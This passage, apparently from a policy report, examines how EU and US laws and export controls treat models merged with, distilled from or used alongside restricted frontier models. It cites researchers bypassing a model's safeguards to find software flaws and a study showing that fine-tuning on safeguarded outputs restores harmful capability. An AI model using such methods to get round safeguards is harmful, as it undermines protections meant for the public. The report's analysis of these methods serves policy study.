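The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act. It has been under pressure to do so since at least August 2025, when MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision.

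LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's summary of the amendment doesn't mention the compute threshold.

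Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also recognise that developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

The merge of the 9 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 models would fall far below a threshold of 10^26. The Commission would then have to rely on designation for any dangerous model between 10^25 and 10^26, as it already does for small models distilled from large ones. But the same internal note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. For merged and distilled models, clearer capability criteria would probably help more than a new compute threshold.

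### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce the model's risks and have the model withdrawn from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

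A draft regulation on how the Commission will carry out evaluations covers access to a model's interface, weights and source code, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. It also sets out how the Commission would choose independent experts to help, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. An investigator who had the weights of a merged model and its suspected parents could check whether simple arithmetic on the parents' weights produced the merge. This check wouldn't reveal a distilled model's teacher, so the investigator would need records of the training data.

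The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A team of 36 could not test every merged model posted online. It depends on providers to come forward, and most people who merge or distil someone else's model currently have no clear duty to do so.

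## How US laws and export orders treat derived models

US lawmakers and officials have written three rules that dealt in detail with models made from other models, but none took effect. California's governor vetoed a bill that covered altered copies of large models. New York removed a clause on distillation before the law was due to take effect. The Commerce Department dropped an export rule two days before companies had to comply. The remaining state laws count further training of an existing model but don't mention distillation or merging.

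### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced a US reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to report to the government on any model trained with more than that, including the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

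The order had no rule for adding up the compute behind a model with several ancestors. A fine-tuned copy of a model above the threshold would presumably have been above it too, because its weights had gone through the same training. For a distilled student, only the compute used to train its own weights would have counted. The order's definition of a "dual-use" model included models with dangerous abilities that the developer had tried to block, so safeguards made no difference, and Fable and Mythos would have had the same status.

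California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was much more specific. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train, and also their "derivatives", which were:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP
- a copy that someone had changed after training in other ways
- a copy "combined with other software"

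Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more compute than that, at a cost of over $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The EU's one-third rule has a similar cut-off but can leave a modified model with no responsible provider. SB 1047 avoided that gap, but critics thought its approach was unfair to developers of open-weight models, who can't control how others use downloaded copies.

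The California bill would probably have treated a merged model as a derivative. An Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version describes fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights, and the final bill specified that fine-tuning meant exposing the model to additional data. Merging adjusts the weights without new data, so it would have been one of the "other ways" of changing a copy. If both parents were covered models, both developers could have been responsible for the merged model. A distilled student isn't a copy of its teacher, so the bill would have covered it only if its own training passed the threshold.

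The words "combined with other software" might have covered some joint uses, such as a program that runs a covered model alongside an open one. They fit less well if the program only sends questions to the covered model over the internet, because the program's maker has no copy of that model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A small model distilled from a restricted one could pose that danger, and the bill would not have covered it.

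### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It doesn't ban any model for being too capable, so a developer who stayed below its threshold would mainly avoid these disclosure requirements.

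SB 53 applies to foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes compute used for "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025) that, in the statute's words, "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

Suppose a company takes an open model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the new model is a "frontier model" under the law. It is less clear whether the company is a "frontier developer", which the statute defines as a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The company is well below the threshold if only its own compute counts, but above it if the original training run counts as well. The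 main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, which excludes most people who fine-tune or merge downloaded models.

Merging could be a "material modification", since it can greatly change a model's abilities, but it adds almost no compute. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would produce a frontier model only if SB 53 counted the training of both, as the European Commission does. The law refers to one original training run and one preceding model, which suggests that it doesn't count both.

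The definition does not mention distillation either. If an organisation trained Kimi on Mythos's answers, California, like the EU, would not count the compute used to train Mythos towards Kimi's total. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions each year from 2027, so it could propose a rule for models trained this way.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute to train, and models distilled from them. It described distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes. The amended version dropped the distillation clause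 and the dollar threshold, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The lost clause would have been of limited use against outsiders. According to Cooley, its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, including more than $5 million on one frontier model. The 6 × 10^21 FLOP needed to train Kimi on Mythos's answers would cost roughly $10,000 at ordinary cloud prices. Developers could also have disputed whether the clause covered a student model that was as large as its teacher or had learned only one of the teacher's skills. The clause would mostly have covered large companies that distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

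New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's definition of a frontier model, so further training should count the same way. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like SB 53, it places its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump has issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and setting such a law aside would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI created a voluntary way for developers to work with the federal government before releasing frontier models.

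### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie. The rule included exceptions for some transfers to allied countries. It didn't control published weights, however much compute had gone into them.

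A company might also download an open model, train it further and keep the new weights private. The rule would have controlled the new model only if the extra training was substantial, and Perkins Coie mentions limits of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25%. The extra training in the Kimi example is less than 1/4,000 of the first limit. A company could therefore have been free to export a student model that had learned from a controlled model, because the student started from an open one.

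The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was stricter about altered copies of controlled weights. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended to certain models produced abroad with advanced US chips, including those modified by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging would presumably be another such technique, so a merge containing controlled weights could have remained subject to export controls, much as a mixture containing listed waste stays hazardous.

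Foreign data centres that BIS had approved could fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25% of the operations in its original training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that limit is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3 × 10^25 under SB 1047 and 3.3 × 10^25 under the EU's one-third rule. All three figures are far above what merging or most distillation into an existing model requires.

The data-centre rules also allowed customers to use controlled models over the internet. A foreign company could have bought a model's answers and trained its own model on them. BIS required data centres to protect the weights from extraction by limiting how quickly information could leave through each interface, but a company doesn't need a model's weights to train on its answers.

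BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS planned to publish a formal notice and, later, a replacement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it.

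### The June 2026 directive

Thirteen months later, the Commerce Department went further than the abandoned rule by restricting access to two models as well as the export of their weights. Its letter of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" anywhere in the world or providing them to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

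Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

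Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, nobody needed to combine Fable with another model to get that ability. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted.

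On 26 June, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Miller reported that Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help with standards for later models.

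Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A classifier protects a model only while the developer runs it. It could keep some dangerous answers out of a student's training data, but neither the student nor a merge made from leaked weights would include the classifier.

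### Would an order naming Mythos cover a model made from it?

The directive required a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in Harvard Law Review, but it also used the looser phrase "the Mythos or Fable models". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. If the directive had still been in force, the narrower wording would not have covered these models, but the looser wording might have.

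The wording hardly matters for Anthropic's own new versions. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence, and it could have sent another to cover them. A model that someone else derived from Mythos would be harder to restrict, because the letter was addressed to Anthropic and Commerce would first have to discover the new model and identify its maker.

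A fine-tuned copy or a merge contains altered weights from the named model, and Commerce could argue that exporting it means exporting the model's technology. However, foreign-made technology that incorporates controlled US technology is usually exempt if the controlled part makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. It isn't clear how to value one parent model's share of a merged model.

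A distilled student model contains none of the named model's weights, so the directive almost certainly would not have covered it. Commerce would have needed to add something like "or any model trained on their outputs", much as the 2025 tar sands bill adds oil derived from bitumen. Even that wording might not cover a student whose maker posted it online, as in the opening example, because export regulations exclude software that is already widely available.

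Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish a general control based on them. Such a control could cover a student model with those features, whatever its name or origin, though BIS would still need a way to find it.

### The rules compared

In the table below, the restricted model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, the open one took less, and an outsider combines them using very little compute. To merge them, the outsider would need the restricted model's leaked weights.

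| Rule | Merge | Distilled student | Joint use | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Company developing the model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably covered | Not covered | Possibly covered | Original developer |
| SB 53 (in force) | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier developer, mainly if revenue exceeds $500 million |
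| RAISE Act, 2025 text (amended) | Unclear | Covered if smaller than the teacher and similarly capable | Not covered | Developer with over $100 million in compute spending |
| RAISE Act, current text (from January 2027) | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million |
| AI Diffusion Framework (rescinded) | Probably covered if unpublished | Not covered | Not covered | Exporter of the weights |
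| June 2026 directive (withdrawn) | Arguable | Not covered | Foreign access needed a licence | Anthropic |

The directive affected joint use because using Mythos alongside an open model requires access to Mythos. It would also have stopped foreign users from collecting new answers for distillation. But Commerce's power to control access is doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on those opinions since.

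A *Harvard Law Review* essay predicts that Commerce will argue that giving customers access to a model amounts to releasing it, because they can distil it. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules already exempt the finished, machine-readable form of a program from controls on releases to foreigners within the United States, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, however, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the government's authority plausible.

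On 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the directive, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly authorize BIS to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill, which was still pending at the end of June, as a sign that BIS did not already have that power.

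## Training an open model on a restricted model's outputs

In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build a new model, Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). If the accusation is right, something close to the opening example has already happened, with Fable in place of Mythos. The EU doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, and the laws in California and New York don't mention distillation. How much this matters depends on how much of a teacher's ability a student can learn.

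### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A student model can train on the teacher's probabilities or only on the text the teacher wrote.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the student wrongly favours Sydney:

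| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 40% | +50 | +60 |
| Sydney | 7% | 50% | −43 | −50 |
| Melbourne | 2% | 5% | −3 | −5 |
| Anything else | 1% | 5% | −4 | −5 |

Each push is the target minus the student's current probability, in percentage points. With full probabilities, the target is the teacher's own figure. With text alone, it is 100% for the word the teacher wrote, here Canberra, and zero for everything else. Training moves the student's weights in these directions by reducing one of two losses:

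full probabilities: L = −Σ p(w) · ln q(w)

text alone: L = −ln q(w*)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and w* is the word the teacher generated. Neither formula contains the teacher's weights, so the student's developer does not need them.

A single written answer doesn't show what probability the teacher assigned to it, or that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. But if the teacher answered the same prompt thousands of times, it would write "Sydney" about 7% of the time, and the average update to the student would match the one from the full probabilities. A student can therefore learn the same thing from text, but it needs more examples because text is noisier.

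Companies that distil their own models can use the full probabilities. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models this way from a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI reserves the term "knowledge distillation" for this method and calls the use of text alone "training on synthetic data". Outsiders usually have to train on text alone, because developers of restricted models rarely reveal the full probabilities and the two models may not share a vocabulary.

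An outsider writes prompts on the subject the student should learn and collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The outsider then discards the bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the maths against known solutions, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Some developers add a stage in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades them.

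### How much ability transfers

DeepSeek measured this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced its reasoning model R1. The company had trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for correct answers. It then put together about 800,000 examples with R1's help and fine-tuned several open models on them, including some from Alibaba's Qwen family. As a baseline, it trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. The scores are percentages:

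| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | General maths (MATH-500) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

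The large student closed 78% of the gap between the baseline and the teacher in competition maths, 66% in programming and 43% in science. The student with 7 billion weights beat the much larger baseline on both maths tests, but not on the other two tests.

R1 was an open model and DeepSeek owned it, so nobody was evading a limit. The student models learned from text alone, which is also what a customer of a restricted model gets. But that text included R1's full reasoning, and developers of restricted models now usually hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. An outsider who trained on answers without the reasoning might see a smaller gain.

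A student model may need few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, paired with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Gemini, the teacher, scored 60.0%. The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three percentage points, but the improvement is too large to be luck.

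Training the s1 model took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, even at the chips' full speed, or 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold. Muennighoff and colleagues think so few examples were enough because the student had already seen much reasoning in pre-training, and fine-tuning only brought out that ability. If so, distillation works best on a student that already knows most of what a task requires, as today's open models often do.

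Students fall short when they lack the knowledge or the capacity for a task. The smallest student in the table scored 83.9% on general maths but 16.9% on programming. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style so well that human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT. But the models had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. A distilled student can therefore seem closer to its teacher in ability than it is, especially to someone who judges it by conversation.

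DeepSeek also concluded that distillation is an efficient way to pass an ability from one model to another, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If so, a developer who relies on distillation would tend to produce models weaker than the teacher, at least in the skills the teacher supplies.

The restricted model's safeguards don't reliably carry over to the open model. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded model could close about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

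### Compute that the usual count misses

Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute in distillation: training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce its outputs. Regulators typically count only the student's training. Epoch's main example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. If the teacher's training compute is 1, the total is 0.03 when only the student's training is counted and at least 1.03 when the teacher is included.

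Generating the teacher's output can also take substantial compute. Producing synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training budget, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. Reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, usually don't count.

Even a complete count of compute would treat all FLOP as equal, although some improve a model much more than others. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training that probably turned GPT-4o into o1 used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also reasons for longer before it answers. Distillation can pass on the results of this kind of training, so a student model may gain a lot from a stage that adds little to its teacher's total compute. Epoch AI suggests supplementing compute thresholds with capability tests and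 with rules for whole companies or particular uses.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to close the gap. One is to regulate every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, regardless of the student's compute. This resembles the EPA's derived-from rule, and it would also cover a company that trained a large teacher, never released it and sold only the student. The other is to lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. They assume distillation cuts compute about tenfold, so the EU's threshold would fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, and a US threshold of 10^26 would fall to 10^25.

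The evidence for a tenfold saving in compute is mixed. Some of it concerns model size. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. MiniMA, distilled from a Llama 2 model, took 50 times less compute. But in the one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute, only a 2.5-fold saving. They acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure the saving.

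The difference matters for the student in the earlier EU example, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and learned partly from a teacher that took 10^26:

| Rule | Compute that counts (FLOP) | Limit (FLOP) | Is the student covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's current count | Student: 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| Threshold lowered tenfold | Student: 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Yes |
| Threshold lowered 2.5 times | Student: 3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | No |
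| Any student of a covered teacher | Teacher: 10^26 | 10^25 | Yes |

Only 10 billion of this student's 10 trillion training tokens, or one in a thousand, came from the teacher. They are unlikely to have saved nine-tenths of the compute for the whole model, although they might have done so for one narrow skill. The lower threshold would still apply in full, as it would to a student that had learned from only a hundred answers. A regulator could apply the lower threshold only above a minimum share of teacher-written data, but s1 improved greatly with 1,000 examples, so any minimum low enough to cover it would also cover a great many harmless models.

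Both proposals would also miss some capable students. DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion weights took roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, including its original pre-training, which is just under the lowered EU threshold. Its teacher, R1, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the ordinary threshold. Under the rule based on the teacher, a company could also distil a covered model into a student below the threshold, then use that student to teach another. The rule as written wouldn't apply to the second student, because its teacher would be below the threshold.

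### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. They had held more than 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and neutral replies to politically sensitive questions |
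| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would have made good training data. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, in effect using it as a reward model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

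The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much each company gained. DeepSeek made the fewest, but its 150,000 were still 150 times the number of examples s1 used. Training on all 16 million would take little compute. If each contained 2,000 tokens, training a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the lowest figure in the EU's one-third rule.

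Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. Anthropic competes with all three, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for tighter export controls, which it favours. But other companies reported similar activity. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and get around its access restrictions, and Google described attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, publicly warned about distillation by Chinese companies.

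None of this shows how much the Chinese models improved. Just Security supports sanctions but accepts that outsiders can hardly measure the gain. Measuring it would require comparing a company's model with a version trained without the Claude data, as DeepSeek did with its own Qwen models, and only the company could run that comparison.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Distillation of American models is common in China beyond these three companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI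 model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was reusing the answer to one expensive query. A Chinese team can pay for a difficult answer once and train any number of models on it. The Shanghai researchers worried that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

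The Chinese government encourages distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but the documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

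A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits the experiments better. Distillation can bring out a skill quickly, but the student still needs a strong base model, which someone has to pay to train.

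American developers have since made distillation harder, reportedly with some effect. Z.AI, another Chinese company, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, according to two people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power. That delay would result from a US rule on chips in foreign data centres, which took effect on 19 November, rather than from the safeguards.

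The explanation for Z.AI's delay comes from one anonymous source. Still, such a delay is roughly what one would expect if distillation speeds up development but is not essential to it. Z.AI released a different model, GLM-5.4, in the same week, and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times its size.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Congress on 15 April 2026. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to train or improve another model, by getting around access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, such as many coordinated accounts sending a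 large volume of queries on a few skills. Training that the owner permits is not an attack.

As introduced, the bill would have the State Department identify foreign attackers and the resellers that supply them with accounts, and publish a list of the attackers. A committee of officials would then decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts what US companies may export to them. That decision would cover only attacks identified after the initial assessment, so the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February might not count. The president could also freeze the property of any company identified, including for earlier attacks.

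These penalties all apply to companies, not to models. Even if Moonshot were on the Entity List, anyone could still download and use Kimi, or train another model on its outputs. The bill also covers only foreign attackers, so an American organisation that trained Kimi on Mythos's answers would at most breach its contract.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that Chinese companies learn from one another's published methods and open models, so an ability one company takes from Claude can reach others that never used Claude. Rules aimed at named companies can't easily stop this. Under full sanctions, the many American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would need to know whether they could keep using those models.

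The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April as part of a package on export controls. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* welcomed the package. On 23 April, the White House promised in a memorandum to share information with AI companies and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible.

In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) proposed adding the whole Act to a larger bill, probably the annual defence bill. The Act was apparently still not law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the Act will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

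A narrower bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. It would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The agency would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

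One of its sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, thinks Chinese companies are choosing to stay six to twelve months behind and distil American models for 5 to 10% of what the originals cost. A cost of 10% would match the tenfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos assume, though Harrigan was talking about total spending.

### The case for letting everyone distil

Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, would let American developers of open-weight models do it, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). He wants them to be free to buy a model's answers openly and train on them, whatever the seller's terms say, but he doesn't defend using fake accounts or stolen credentials.

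Tan has two arguments. One is that AI companies trained their models on vast amounts of other people's work without asking, so they are in a weak position to control what customers do with the results. The other is that open models distilled from the leaders would make concentration of power less likely. Tan's nightmare is a single company that has the best model and leaves everyone else behind. Tan still wants the leading companies to keep a price premium large enough to stay in business, and calls the balance "a tightrope".

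The fairness argument is somewhat persuasive against a company that objects to distillation for commercial reasons. It is much less so against a restriction meant to keep a dangerous ability from the public, because a student model with that ability would be just as dangerous if its developer had paid for every answer used to train it.

Some large companies take a milder position. In July, 35 American technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter that described distillation as common industry practice. They asked the government not to respond to disputes over security and intellectual property with broad restrictions on open-weight models, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *美国35家科技公司联名呼吁政府支持开放权重模型，避免限制中国AI发展* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, shared the letter and said people should use good Chinese open models. Many of the signatories sell chips,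 cloud services or software, and would lose business if customers could get good AI only through a few companies' own services.

If the government adopted Tan's proposal, Anthropic could still decide who may use Mythos, but it couldn't forbid a vetted organisation from training Kimi on Mythos's answers and publishing the result. Anthropic would then have a good reason to turn away more organisations, including some that want Mythos only to find and fix flaws in their own software.

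## Using an open and a restricted model together

An organisation with access to Mythos could also use it alongside Kimi without training either model. Kimi might do most of a long job and pass only the hardest questions to Mythos. This would create no new model to which a compute threshold could apply. While California's SB 1047 was still a bill, the lawyer Harned wrote in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that it was unclear how such thresholds would treat a group of models that are each under the limit.

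Adding up the training compute of every model in the group would be as absurd as counting every teacher model's compute in full. Under that rule, a trivial program that sent GPT-4 one question a day would exceed the EU's threshold.

### Voting, routing and dividing a task

Voting is the simplest kind of joint use. Suppose three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least two of the models are:

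0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

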